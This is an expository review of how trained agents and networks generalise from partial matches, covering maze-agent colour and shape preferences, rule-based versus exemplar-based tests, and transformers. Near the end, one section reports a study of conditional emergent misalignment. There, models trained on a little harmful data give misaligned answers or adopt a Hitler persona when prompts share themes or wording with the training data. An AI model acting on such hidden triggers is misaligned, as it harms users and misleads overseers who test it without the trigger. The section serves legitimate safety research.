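To check the method, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of its pairs and predicted the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. The predicted shares were off by about nine percentage points on average. Some of this error is unavoidable, because with 100 episodes even a perfect prediction would be off by about four points on average for an evenly matched pair, and by more if some episodes ended at neither object.

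This accuracy shows that most agents rank the objects fairly consistently. It isn't evidence of how they arrive at the ranking, because an exact matcher would also have consistent scores, with one object far above the other 23.

### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young measure a feature's effect by averaging the scores of all the objects that have it. Among agents trained on a single goal without a distractor, the trained shape generally scored higher than the trained colour. The cross had the strongest effect and black had the weakest.

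Agents did not always prefer shape to colour, however. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Both agents were trained on the same red, so how strongly they preferred it depended on the shape paired with it. Testing only the red diamond would have suggested that agents prefer colour to shape.

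Most scores were negative. The agents typically did not pursue most of the objects, although those trained on a greater variety of features pursued more of them. The agents therefore pursued an object only if it had something they had learned to value, not simply because it was a coloured shape in a maze.

Training on one feature also changed the value of features absent from training, which Brown and Young call feature confusion. Some of these effects make visual sense. In the model they fitted to the choices, training on the diamond raises the value of the circle, while training on the cross lowers the value of the ring. The hollow diamond gains value from training on the ring but hardly any from training on the solid diamond. At 16 × 16 pixels, the values the network learns may depend more on whether a shape has a hole in it than on whether it has corners.

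Agents trained on two goals in sequence kept much of what they had learned from the first. One agent, trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross, came to value crosses but still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross. To confirm the pattern, Brown and Young compared training pipelines that differed only in one feature of the first goal. Agents valued a feature much more if it had been in their first goal, even though it was missing from the second.

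When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the shared feature and suppressed the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. Psychologists would call this blocking, because red already predicted the reward. Agents were often much less likely to value the cross when it came in the second goal than in the first. When the goals shared no feature, the order of training made little difference.

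The training curves offer independent evidence of feature matching. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly. In some pipelines it did not drop, and Brown and Young point out that the new goal in these cases contained a feature the agent had already generalised to. An agent that matched goals exactly would have had to learn the new goal from scratch. Only one object was present during training, so this result does not depend on how pairs of objects were scored.

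### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also wanted to predict an agent's preferences using only its training history. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The first step is to describe each object by a list φ of ten entries, one for each colour and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros everywhere else. The object's value is

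v = φ · Sw

Here w is the list of ten numbers that training changes (the latent variables), and S is the ten-by-ten saliency matrix. Each agent has its own w, but all agents share one S. The matrix allows some features to gain value faster than others and training on one feature to affect another.

The second step turns values into probabilities of reaching object A, object B or neither, which are proportional to e^(v_A), e^(v_B) and 1 respectively. This is the Elo formula on a different scale.

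The third step simulates training. Let P be the probability that the simulated agent goes to its goal. The method repeatedly adjusts w to increase

J = P + τh(P)

where h(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P) is the entropy of the choice. Entropy is highest when P is one half, so the second term stops the simulated agent from becoming completely certain, and τ sets the strength of that effect. When the goal is the only object in the maze, each adjustment is

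Δw = (1 − τv) P(1 − P) Sᵀφ

Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ because the first factor is then zero, much as the Rescorla–Wagner rule stops learning when the prediction error is zero. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the goal's value settles at about 1.43, which corresponds to an 81% chance of reaching it. The middle factor affects only the speed of learning. Sᵀφ, which depends on the goal's features, determines the direction of the adjustment.

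If a distractor is present, the adjustment also subtracts a multiple of the distractor's Sᵀφ, which partly cancels what the agent would have learned from features that the goal and the distractor share. For a second goal, the simulation continues from the values w had after the first goal.

Every adjustment to w also changes the value of objects the agent has never seen. For an object with features φ′, the change is proportional to φ′ · SSᵀφ. The matrix SSᵀ therefore acts as a similarity measure, fitted to the agents' behaviour rather than to human judgement. Its diagonal entries give the strength of each feature, and its other entries give how much training on one feature carries over to another.

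Brown and Young fitted 57 numbers in all (55 entries of S, τ and a common starting value for w) to the roughly 82,000 combinations of agent and pair. These are the resulting strengths of the features that appeared in training:

| Feature | Strength |
|---|---|
| Cross | 8.88 |
| Ring | 6.14 |
| Plus | 6.12 |
| Blue | 4.84 |
| Red | 4.52 |
| Diamond | 3.50 |
| Black | 1.59 |

The diamond is weaker than red and blue, which agrees with the behaviour of the agent trained on the red diamond. The hollow diamond has a fitted strength of 1.45, even lower than black's, but no agent trained on that shape, so the number is weak evidence of how quickly agents would learn to value it.

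### What one shared feature is worth

The fitted matrix gives a value for every partial match. If w starts at zero and training runs until the goal's value stops rising, the value of another object, as a fraction of the goal's value, is

φ′ · SSᵀφ / φ · SSᵀφ

Suppose the goal is a red cross. The calculation needs these entries of SSᵀ:

| | Red | Cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 |
| Blue | −0.477 | −0.125 |
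| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 |
| Ring | 0.449 | −1.456 |

The score for two objects is the sum of the entries for each feature of one with each feature of the other. The red cross compared with itself scores 4.516 − 0.414 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 12.570. A blue cross compared with the red cross scores −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866, about 0.63 of the red cross's score with itself. On the same comparison, a red ring scores 3.095 (0.25) and a blue ring scores −1.609 (−0.13).

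The blue cross and the red ring each share one feature with the goal, the red cross, but the blue cross is worth two and a half times as much as the red ring. A graded probe that went from the red cross to the red ring to the blue ring would therefore show a steep early drop, while one that went through the blue cross would show a gentler drop first and a steeper one after. Both curves would be correct, but a researcher who saw only one would misjudge how the agent generalises.

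The zero start makes the arithmetic simple, but the fitted starting value is −0.372, which gives every object a negative value before training. Its effect is easiest to see in the chance that the simulated agent goes to each object when nothing else is in the maze:

| Object | Value relative to the goal, zero start | Chance of reaching it, zero start | Chance of reaching it, fitted start |
|---|---|---|---|
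| Red cross | 1.00 | 81% | 81% |
| Blue cross | 0.63 | 71% | 64% |
| Red ring | 0.25 | 59% | 21% |
| Blue ring | −0.13 | 45% | 10% |

The order of the four objects is the same either way, but with the fitted start the simulated agent ignores the red ring in about four episodes out of five. An experimenter who tested only red objects of other shapes could easily conclude that the agent needed an exact match, although it would still go to a blue cross most of the time. These percentages are predictions of the model, since Brown and Young always tested their agents with two objects.

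The same matrix reproduces the suppression of new features. The next table again assumes a zero start and full convergence, and gives the value of each feature as a fraction of the goal's final value:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

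After training on the red diamond, red is worth 0.56 and the cross shape −0.14, so a red cross is already worth 0.42. The second stage adds only the remaining 0.58, which is split between red and the cross shape. The cross shape therefore ends at 0.25 instead of the 0.67 it would have reached without the first stage. In the reverse order, the cross shape keeps most of its value. The diamond's value barely falls when the goal changes, because the simulated agent has no reason to unlearn it under the second goal.

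The same series of test objects can therefore produce different curves for two agents that are equally good at reaching a red cross. For the agent trained only on the red cross, removing the colour reduces generalisation only a little, while removing the shape reduces it a lot. These effects are reversed for the agent trained on the red diamond first. Anyone running a graded test on an agent with a longer training history needs to know that history.

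### Do feature values add up?

Brown and Young's model assumes that an object is worth the sum of its colour and its shape. They test the assumption by comparing the model with several alternatives. The loss in the comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes match the observed ones and grows as they move apart:

| Model | Fitted numbers | Loss |
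|---|---|---|
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 |
| Last training goal only | 57 | 0.2041 |
| No effects between features | 12 | 0.1765 |
| No effects between features, but with feature pairs | 67 | 0.1605 |
| Both goals at once, ignoring their order | 57 | 0.1534 |
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.1513 |
| A separate value for every feature in every agent | 2,980 | 0.1247 |
| A separate value for every object in every agent | 7,152 | 0.0921 |

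The last two rows are the most useful for deciding between feature matching and exact matching. They show fits to the observed choices, not predictions from training. The first uses ten feature values per agent and the second uses 24 object values. Object values can represent any ranking, including an exact matcher's, while feature values can represent only rankings produced by adding a colour value and a shape value. Object values reduce the loss by 0.2758 relative to equal chances, and feature values reduce it by 0.2432, about 88% as much.

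This is good evidence that additive features describe most of the agents' behaviour, but a model can beat the equal-chance baseline without capturing much about how an agent combines colour and shape. The baseline assumes that a third of all episodes end at neither object, so a model can do so by learning how often the agent reaches either one. Brown and Young's own model predicts the preferred object in 88% of pairs when "neither" counts as an outcome, and in 79% when they discard those episodes and rescale the rest. The rescaling probably makes the task harder by magnifying small differences between objects that the agent rarely reaches. Without the rescaled losses for the last two rows, nobody can tell how much of the 88% reflects preferences between objects.

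The remaining 12% is also hard to interpret, but some objects probably do have values that differ from the sum of their parts. A model with more parameters always fits some noise, but the effect should be small here. Each agent contributed 27,600 episodes, and 14 extra parameters fitted to that many independent episodes should reduce the loss by only about 0.0003 by chance. The actual reduction is 0.0326.

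A difference between the agents' choices and the sum of the colour and shape effects does not necessarily mean that agents respond to particular combinations. The sum is calculated on the scale of the choice rule, so an agent that adds features on another scale would also produce a difference. Choices made a third of the way down a maze might also depend on whether the network detected the object at all, which could depend on colour and shape together.

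The model with feature pairs includes terms for combinations such as "red and cross together", like the combination units in some elemental models. Adding these terms to the model without effects between features reduces the loss from 0.1765 to 0.1605, so combinations may matter. However, latent policy gradients reach a loss of 0.1513 with fewer parameters and no pair terms, by letting training on one feature affect another. The pair terms might only be making up for the absence of those effects. Testing a model with both would show whether pair terms reduce the loss further.

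There is a sharper test that needs only the Elo scores. If colour and shape add up, then for an agent trained on a red cross

V(blue cross) + V(red ring) = V(red cross) + V(blue ring)

In the worked example, both sides come to about 0.87. On Pearce's configural account, with equally salient features, each partial match would have a value of 1/4, the red cross 1 and the blue ring 0, so the left side would be 1/2 and the right side 1. The gap would be even larger for an exact matcher, because the partial matches would have no more value than the blue ring. Researchers could calculate the gap for each agent and check whether all departures from additivity have the same sign.

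That comparison would also focus on the right objects. The trained object appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, so a model that badly underestimated how strongly an exact matcher prefers its goal would still do well on most of the test. Better evidence against exact matching comes from specific choices, such as the preference for crosses in untrained colours, and from the training curves that did not drop.

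The rest of the table supports the training part of the model. When Brown and Young fit the shared numbers to three quarters of the agents and predict the other quarter, the loss rises only to 0.1532. When they fit the model only to agents with one goal, its loss on agents with two goals is 0.1851, about half that of equal chances (0.3776). A model that uses only the last goal does much worse, so early training clearly has a lasting effect. But a model that treats both goals as simultaneous is almost as good as the full one. The order of training does matter, as the red cross and red diamond show, but it explains little of the overall variation.

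### What the design leaves open

These results come from one network design, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single seed for each pipeline. The fitted strengths combine data from all the agents, so they are less noisy than any one agent's scores, but Brown and Young give no margin of error for them.

The choice of colours is another limit. No two colours share a lit channel, so any finding that colours count for less than shapes covers only single-channel colours.

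The colours may be weakly graded by the dark channels they share. Agents could see black objects, so the floor cannot be black. If it is white, a red object stands out because it is dark in green and blue, a blue object because it is dark in red and green, and a black object because it is dark in all three. Black would then share two dark channels with red and two with blue, while red and blue would share only one. The fitted matrix has a similar order. Its entries for black with each of the other colours are positive (0.49 to 0.69), and those among red, green and blue are negative (−0.30 to −0.70). With so few entries, this could be a coincidence. Training agents on yellow, cyan and purple objects would test it properly.

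### Why shape here and colour in the earlier maze?

Langosco and colleagues found that agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found the same in most of the agents they trained on yellow lines. Brown and Young found that shape usually influences choices more than colour does. The two sets of experiments differ in several ways, and nobody appears to have varied these one at a time, so every explanation for the different results is untested in the mazes.

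Low resolution is the simplest explanation for the original experiment's result. The objects were only a few pixels in size, which is enough to show a colour but hardly a shape. Low resolution explains the later result less easily, because each cell of the simplified maze is about 13 pixels wide, compared with 16 for Brown and Young.

Object size might also affect which feature an agent prefers. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained a standard image network on pictures that each contained two features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. They then tested it on new combinations whose features indicated different classes. The network preferred whichever feature covered more pixels. When they made the large features small and the small ones large, the preferences reversed. After accounting for size, they found no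 general preference for colour, shape or texture.

In Wolff and Wolff's pictures, the colour and the shape belonged to separate objects. If the gem covers more pixels than the line, the supposed preference for colour could partly be a preference for the larger object. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to Brown and Young's comparison, because a red cross has as many red pixels as cross pixels. Size could still explain why some shapes are stronger than others, and counting the pixels in Brown and Young's six shapes would be an easy first check.

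Wolff and Wolff also found that a network relied less on two colours as they became more alike, and less on a feature that appeared in fewer of the training pictures for its class. Something similar might explain why black is weak, since the walls are also black and the colour is a poor guide to where the goal is. But black alone does not produce the overall result. With black excluded, the average strength of the trained colours, red and blue, is 4.7, against 6.2 for the four trained shapes.

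Brown and Young attribute the strong influence of shape to the built-in tendencies of convolutional networks and cite two earlier studies of image classifiers, but neither study supports the idea very well. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) tested whether a network matched a picture to one with the same shape or one with the same colour. The network matched by shape 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another. But it had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, whereas the maze agents started with random weights.

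Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, tested a small convolutional network before any training. It matched objects by colour 42% of the time, by shape 38% and by texture 20%, so it had no preference for shape. Training on six examples of each of eight categories defined by shape was enough to produce a strong shape preference. Networks trained on categories defined by colour developed a colour preference instead, and needed less data. This suggests that the shape preference comes from training that rewards attention to shape. The single-goal mazes did not reward attention to shape in particular, because an agent could find the only object by its colour or its shape.

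Other work on classifiers is also evidence against a fixed preference. In *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues tested networks on images with reversed brightness, which keep the shapes but change the colours. Networks with similar accuracy on the original images differed widely in accuracy on the reversed ones, depending on their training data, design and initial weights. The closest parallel to the mazes is *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), in which several cues, including colour and shape, each indicated the right answer during training. On simple synthetic shapes, every network design tested relied on colour far more than on any other cue.

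A general tendency of convolutional networks couldn't explain the disagreement, because both groups of maze researchers used convolutional networks, though particular designs might behave differently. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used a network called IMPALA, and Brown and Young used an older and simpler one whose first filters each cover 8 × 8 pixels, a quarter of the area of a cell. Such a filter can respond to a large part of a cross at once, but whether that makes shape easier to learn is unknown. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* describes earlier experiments in which networks given two equally reliable features usually came to represent the one that was easier to read out from the untrained network. Researchers could measure how easily colour and shape can be read out from both maze networks before training, using both sets of objects.

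The backgrounds also differ, and they seem to have affected colour preferences in the earlier maze. A background that makes one colour stand out could give colour more weight relative to shape. Brown and Young used the same plain style of maze throughout, so their results don't show how much the background matters.

The conflict may also be smaller than it looks. An agent that adds up features prefers the yellow gem to the red line whenever the green channel is worth more than the line shape. Brown and Young's agents compare a single colour with a single shape in much the same way. They value red less than a cross but more than a diamond, so their preference depends on the shape. If a thin diagonal line is as weak a feature as the diamond, both results follow from the same rule. Training agents on yellow lines in Brown and Young's mazes, and on red crosses in the simplified Procgen maze,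 would show whether the preference depends on the objects or on the rest of the set-up.

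## Partial-match tests in classifiers and language models

An agent that chooses a yellow gem over a red line may have learned a rule about colour alone, or it may compare whole objects with those it saw in training and give colour more weight. In *Distinguishing Rule- and Exemplar-Based Generalization in Learning Systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) designed a test that separates these two possibilities in classifiers, based on experiments on how people learn categories. The test object stays the same, and only the training examples change.

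### One test object, three training sets

In their illustration, a learner sees coloured shapes with invented names. Green objects are "dax", purple ones are "fep", and shape is irrelevant. Each learner trains on one of three sets and then has to name a green circle, which appears in none of them:

| Condition | "Dax" in training | "Fep" in training | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
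| Cue conflict | Green diamond | Purple circle | Either | Either |
| Zero shot | Green diamond | Purple diamond | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond | Purple diamond, purple circle | Dax | Either |

A rule-based learner uses the fewest features that separate the categories, whereas an exemplar-based learner compares a new object with every remembered example on all features.

In the cue-conflict condition, colour and shape predict the name equally well. The green circle matches the dax in colour and the fep in shape, so neither kind of learner has reason to favour either name. Any consistent answer shows a *feature-level bias*, a tendency to learn one feature more readily than another. In the zero-shot condition, both training objects are diamonds and only colour distinguishes them. The green circle shares its colour with the dax and nothing with the fep, so both kinds of learner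 should answer "dax".

Rule-based and exemplar-based learners give different answers in the partial-exposure condition, where they have seen a purple diamond and a purple circle, both called "fep". A rule-based learner infers that shape doesn't matter, so it calls the green circle a "dax". An exemplar-based learner gains nothing from the purple diamond, which shares neither colour nor shape with the green circle. As in the cue-conflict condition, the green circle still matches one example in colour and another in shape, so the learner has no preference between the two labels.

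If A is the proportion of held-out objects that a learner names by colour, the two measures are

feature-level bias = A(cue conflict) − 0.5

exemplar tendency = A(zero shot) − A(partial exposure)

A perfect rule follower has an exemplar tendency of 0. A learner that relies only on similarity falls from 1 to 0.5, so its tendency is 0.5.

The subtraction does not fully separate the two biases. A learner that finds shape much easier than colour can still do well in the zero-shot condition, where shape does not help. In partial exposure, however, every circle it has seen was a fep, so it may call the green circle a fep too. Its exemplar tendency would then be high largely because it prefers shape. The evidence is clearest when the learner finds both features equally easy.

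The single-object mazes resemble the cue-conflict condition because the goal's colour and shape always occur together in training. A choice between a yellow gem and a red line therefore measures feature-level bias and gives little evidence about whether the agent generalises from rules or exemplars.

### Adding features passes for following a rule

The rule-based category is broader than its name suggests, because a learner that simply adds up feature values also falls into it. Let "dax" be worth +1 and "fep" −1, and suppose that training continues until every example has the right value. In partial exposure, the value of the green circle on the elemental account is then

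green diamond − purple diamond + purple circle = 1 − (−1) + (−1) = 1

The diamond and purple values cancel, leaving green plus circle. The result does not depend on how salient each feature is, so a fully trained additive learner answers "dax" even if it learns shape more easily than colour.

On the configural account, with Pearce's similarity formula, two objects that share one of their two features have a similarity of 1/4. After partial exposure, the green diamond settles at a value of 9/7 and the purple circle at −5/7. The green circle resembles each of them equally, so its value is (9/7 − 5/7)/4, or about 0.14. These are the predictions for all three conditions, with equally salient features and a start from zero:

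| Condition | Elemental | Configural |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 0 | 0 |
| Zero shot | 1 | 0.33 |
| Partial exposure | 1 | 0.14 |

A strict exact matcher would not recognise the green circle in any condition, so its zero-shot accuracy should be at chance. High zero-shot accuracy is therefore evidence of feature matching, and partial exposure helps show which kind.

Simulations by Dasgupta and colleagues are consistent with this arithmetic. They used points in a plane, with one coordinate for each feature. Linear logistic regression, which adds up its weighted inputs, showed no exemplar tendency. It showed one when they added the product of the two features as an input, like the combination units in some elemental models. A penalty that pushes unnecessary weights to zero removed the tendency. Gaussian processes, which predict from nearby training points, had a strong exemplar tendency,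 and small neural networks had a weaker one.

### What the networks did

For a test on real text, Dasgupta and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to label film reviews as positive or negative. The distractor was the word "film", which occurs in about half of reviews and equally often in positive and negative ones. The network labelled 84% of the held-out reviews correctly in the zero-shot condition, 30.1% in partial exposure and 19.7% in cue conflict.

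The network had never seen a review containing "film", so exact matching cannot explain the zero-shot figure. The cue-conflict score shows that the network found the word much easier to learn than the sentiment. Either this difference or exemplar-based generalisation could have caused most of the 54-point drop in partial exposure.

Photographs of faces gave better evidence, because the researchers could compare six pairs of features, such as an open mouth and lipstick. The exemplar tendency varied with how easy each feature was to learn. It was never clearly negative, and the fitted trend remained above zero when both features were equally easy to learn. Network size made no difference.

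This tendency can make extra data harmful. In one test, networks had to identify the sex of blond men after training on photographs that included no blond men. They were right 75% of the time if the training photographs contained no blond people, and 60% of the time if they contained blond women. The networks could have classified the women correctly without changing their existing rule, but many evidently came to treat blond hair as a sign of a woman.

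A simpler explanation for the drop is that partial exposure correlates the distractor with the label, and networks are known to learn such correlations. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this with another training mixture that had the same correlation of 0.58, and the drop disappeared. However, by their formula, one in eight photographs in that mixture showed the combination that was otherwise held out. Networks should do better on a combination they have trained on, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the correlation explanation than it appears.

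### What people do

Based on earlier research, Dasgupta and colleagues expected people to go by shape in the cue-conflict condition and by the colour rule in partial exposure, but they did not test people themselves.

Other experiments suggest that people can generalise by rule, but only in some tasks. Taylor and colleagues describe work by Casale and colleagues (2012) in which people sorted lines that varied in length and slope, then were tested on lines outside the range they had practised on. The participants applied the category boundary to the new range when it was easy to put into words, typically because it depended on one feature, but not when it depended on a combination of features that is hard to describe. Macaques and pigeons also failed to extend boundaries that depended on such combinations.

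*Compositional generalization* provides something closer to a graded series for people. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (2022), participants practised four tasks, each made up of several rules, and then tried new combinations of the rules:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Practised | 87.7% |
| New, shares two rules with a practised task | 84.9% |
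| New, shares one rule | 83.5% |
| Guessing | 25% |

The decline is statistically reliable but very shallow. Adults already understand the individual rules, so they need little practice to combine them, whereas a maze agent must learn its features from the training task.

Practice can also change how people generalise. *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning* (2025) reports that people become more exemplar-based, relying more on remembered examples, as a category-learning experiment goes on. The study compared this with relying on an average "prototype", not with following a rule. Even so, testing after ten examples and after several hundred could lead to different conclusions about the same learner.

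### Information in weights and in context

A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, can use information stored in its weights during training and information given in its prompt, or context. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) applied the partial-exposure test to both kinds of information in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

The researchers trained small transformers on artificial objects, each a list of 64 numbers, half of them encoding each feature. In the first experiment, the objects kept the same names throughout training, so the network had to store them in its weights. It named the held-out combination by the rule in all ten training runs. In the second, the network first learned to look up names in its context, where the objects and names changed with every sequence. When the partial-exposure examples appeared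 in the context, it gave the two candidate names equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would. The context also contained a third name, so the researchers could distinguish this even split from random guessing.

The networks that classified film reviews and faces also learned in their weights, but they lost accuracy in partial exposure, so the first result does not mean that learning in the weights always produces rules. These networks had different designs and much messier features, and either difference could have affected the result.

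The tendency to generalise from exemplars in context depended on earlier training. Chan and colleagues trained another transformer on sequences in which the rule always gave the right answer for the held-out combination, and it then followed the rule in new sequences. This shows that a transformer can learn to use rules in context, but the training sequences had the same form as the test. If the predictive feature always occupied the same half of the list, the network could have passed by learning to ignore the other half.

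They also tested language models with up to 70 billion parameters, which was large in 2022. In a typical prompt, a red triangle was called a "hib", a blue square a "fep" and a red square a "hib", and the model had to name a blue triangle. Colour predicted the name, so the rule gave "fep". In another version, the red square was a "fep", so shape predicted the name and the right answer was "hib". When a control prompt left out the red square, as in the cue-conflict condition, the largest model tended to generalise by colour.

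Compared with this control, the largest model shifted towards whichever feature was predictive. The 7-billion-parameter model shifted less, and the 1-billion-parameter model hardly shifted at all. In both versions, the rule's answer was the name that appeared less often in the prompt. A tendency to repeat the more common name would therefore have reduced the shift, but a tendency to use both names equally could have contributed to it.

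Chan and colleagues suggest that training on language leads models to use rules, because language combines words so systematically. Their experiments are consistent with this but did not vary the language data.

### What later work changed

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in a different task. They ranked seven pictures from A to G and trained transformers only on neighbouring pairs, such as A and B or B and C. They tested whether the models could order pairs further apart, such as B and E.

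Transformers that had stored the ranking in their weights could do this, and were more accurate for pictures further apart in the ranking. Those that had to read the ranking from their context could not, because they looked for the matching pair in the context and copied its answer, which works only if the pair is there. Like an exact matcher, they had no basis for answering most new pairs, though they did better on pairs that included the first or last picture.

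After training on linear regression problems, the transformers could order distant pairs in context as well. This is stronger evidence for an effect of earlier training than Chan and colleagues' retraining experiment, because regression problems look nothing like ranked pictures. Geerts and colleagues argue that regression makes a network more likely to give each item its own value and compare the values. If so, the transformers carried over an additive way of representing items, as in the elemental account.

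*Case-Based or Rule-Based* (2024) found the opposite of Chan and colleagues' result for what models learn in their weights. Transformers trained to do addition relied on similar sums from their training and could not generalise to longer numbers. Showing them the intermediate steps did not teach them the rule behind each step. The models also relied on similar cases when the examples were in their context.

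These experiments support the idea that the same network can generalise differently from information in its weights than from information in its context. They do not support a general law that generalisation from weights is rule-based and generalisation from context is exemplar-based, because the task and the earlier training can reverse either pattern.

### Removing features from photographs

Researchers have long debated how much image classifiers rely on texture. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues used cue-conflict pictures, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and concluded that standard convolutional networks rely more on texture than on shape. Burgert and colleagues tested this claim by suppressing one feature at a time in ordinary photographs.

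They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a 3 × 3 or 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces. The coarse grid mainly breaks up the outline of an object, while the fine one also breaks up its parts. A smoothing filter reduced texture but kept most edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table gives the accuracy that remained, as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

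| | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost about as much accuracy from smoothing an image's texture as from shuffling large pieces of the image, and far more from shuffling small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Better training reduced this dependence without changing the network's design. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, came closest to people.

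Comparing the columns requires care because the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measurements, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape. Part of the gap between 80% and 28% may therefore reflect how much of each feature the treatments removed. Comparisons within a column are safer because every network saw the same altered pictures, but some modern training methods alter pictures in ways that resemble shuffling, which could give networks trained that way an advantage.

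Removing features can show that a classifier does not depend on a feature it strongly prefers in a conflict test. Suppose a classifier can recognise a cat equally well from its shape or its fur texture, but follows the texture whenever the two disagree. It would score 100% for texture in a conflict test, yet removing the texture would not lower its accuracy.

Testing several levels of removal is better than testing one. The gap between people and the standard ResNet-50 was 13 percentage points with the coarse grid and 49 with the fine grid. Burgert and colleagues also weakened two features together. Networks did best when only shape remained, did worse with only texture, and could recognise almost nothing from colour alone. The test pictures form a graded series, retaining three, two or one of the original features.

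The same method works for images where nobody could make a sensible conflict picture. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and those trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture. The features a network depends on therefore reflect which ones are useful in its training data, so a result from one set of images is weak evidence about another.

### Prompts that resemble the training data

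Researchers have also tested whether a language model's unwanted behaviour returns when a prompt resembles its training data. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on a small amount of harmful material, such as insecure code. Such training can make a model give harmful or extreme answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

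In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but it gave some when the researchers added a reference to the sea. Its answers were misaligned 4.3% of the time when a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a remark about boredom mentioned a fishing trip. The new prompts shared only a theme with the recipes, so an exact match was not needed to produce misaligned answers.

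Another experiment varied the resemblance in more steps. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that fitted Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. Throughout training, the model also received the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Giving the model an innocent reason for strange answers was meant to stop it from adopting the persona later. They then asked for its name under different instructions:

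| Instruction in the test | How often the model said it was Hitler |
|---|---|
| None | Almost never in most models |
| The training instruction | Nearly 100% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | From 0% to 90%, depending on the seed |
| "Never adopt any unexpected characters" | A substantial share |

The last instruction shares several words with the training instruction but means the opposite, which suggests that the models responded to wording more than to meaning. The request for an unusual answer format seems to have been essential, however. All 90 questions had included it, and the persona did not appear in tests without it. The persona therefore appeared even when the instruction changed, but only if the format request was present, a mixture of feature matching and exact matching.

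The training material may also affect how similar a prompt must be to the original to produce misaligned answers. In a third experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When it trained on another model's answers, the original instruction later produced misaligned answers 21.6% of the time. When it trained on its own answers, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite instructions produced no misaligned answers. The gradient may have narrowed, or it may have dropped overall, making misaligned answers under those other instructions too rare to detect.

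These tests sort instructions into categories that the researchers chose ("similar", "opposite" and "unrelated") rather than measuring similarity on a scale. The instructions also differ in length, meaning and shared words all at once. A graded test would replace the words of the training instruction one at a time, in different orders, and include paraphrases that keep its meaning but none of its words. It would also need many seeds.

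### From single answers to many steps

The partial-exposure test should need little change to work in a maze. A researcher could reward an agent for reaching red lines, give no reward for blue lines or blue gems, and then test it with a red gem. An agent that adds up features should go straight to the gem, while one that compares whole objects should be less likely to approach it. The design depends on the unrewarded objects, which mazes with a single object lack.

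Training examples would be harder to control for an agent than for a classifier, which is trained on pictures in proportions that the researcher sets. An agent that learns early to avoid blue objects will rarely touch them again, so two agents in the same mazes can have very different experience of the blue gem. The researcher would have to record how often each agent reached each object.

A preference share also can't be read like a classifier's score, because it is the outcome of many decisions. Imagine an agent in the middle of a corridor, four steps from an object at either end. If it moves towards the object it prefers with probability p at every step, independently of its earlier moves, it reaches that object first with probability

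1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)⁴)

A preference of 55% at each step becomes a share of 69%, 60% becomes 84%, and 70% becomes 97%. Small differences in preference can therefore look like a sharp jump across a graded series. An agent that commits to one object at the start would not show this effect. Episode length helps to distinguish the two kinds of agent, because a wavering agent with a 60% preference takes about 13 steps on average and a committed one takes four.

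The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained have no memory and can use only what is in their weights, so the contrast between weights and context does not apply to them. It could matter for agents built on language models, whose context may include a record of everything they have done in the current task. Such an agent might follow a rule it learned in training and also imitate examples from a few steps earlier.

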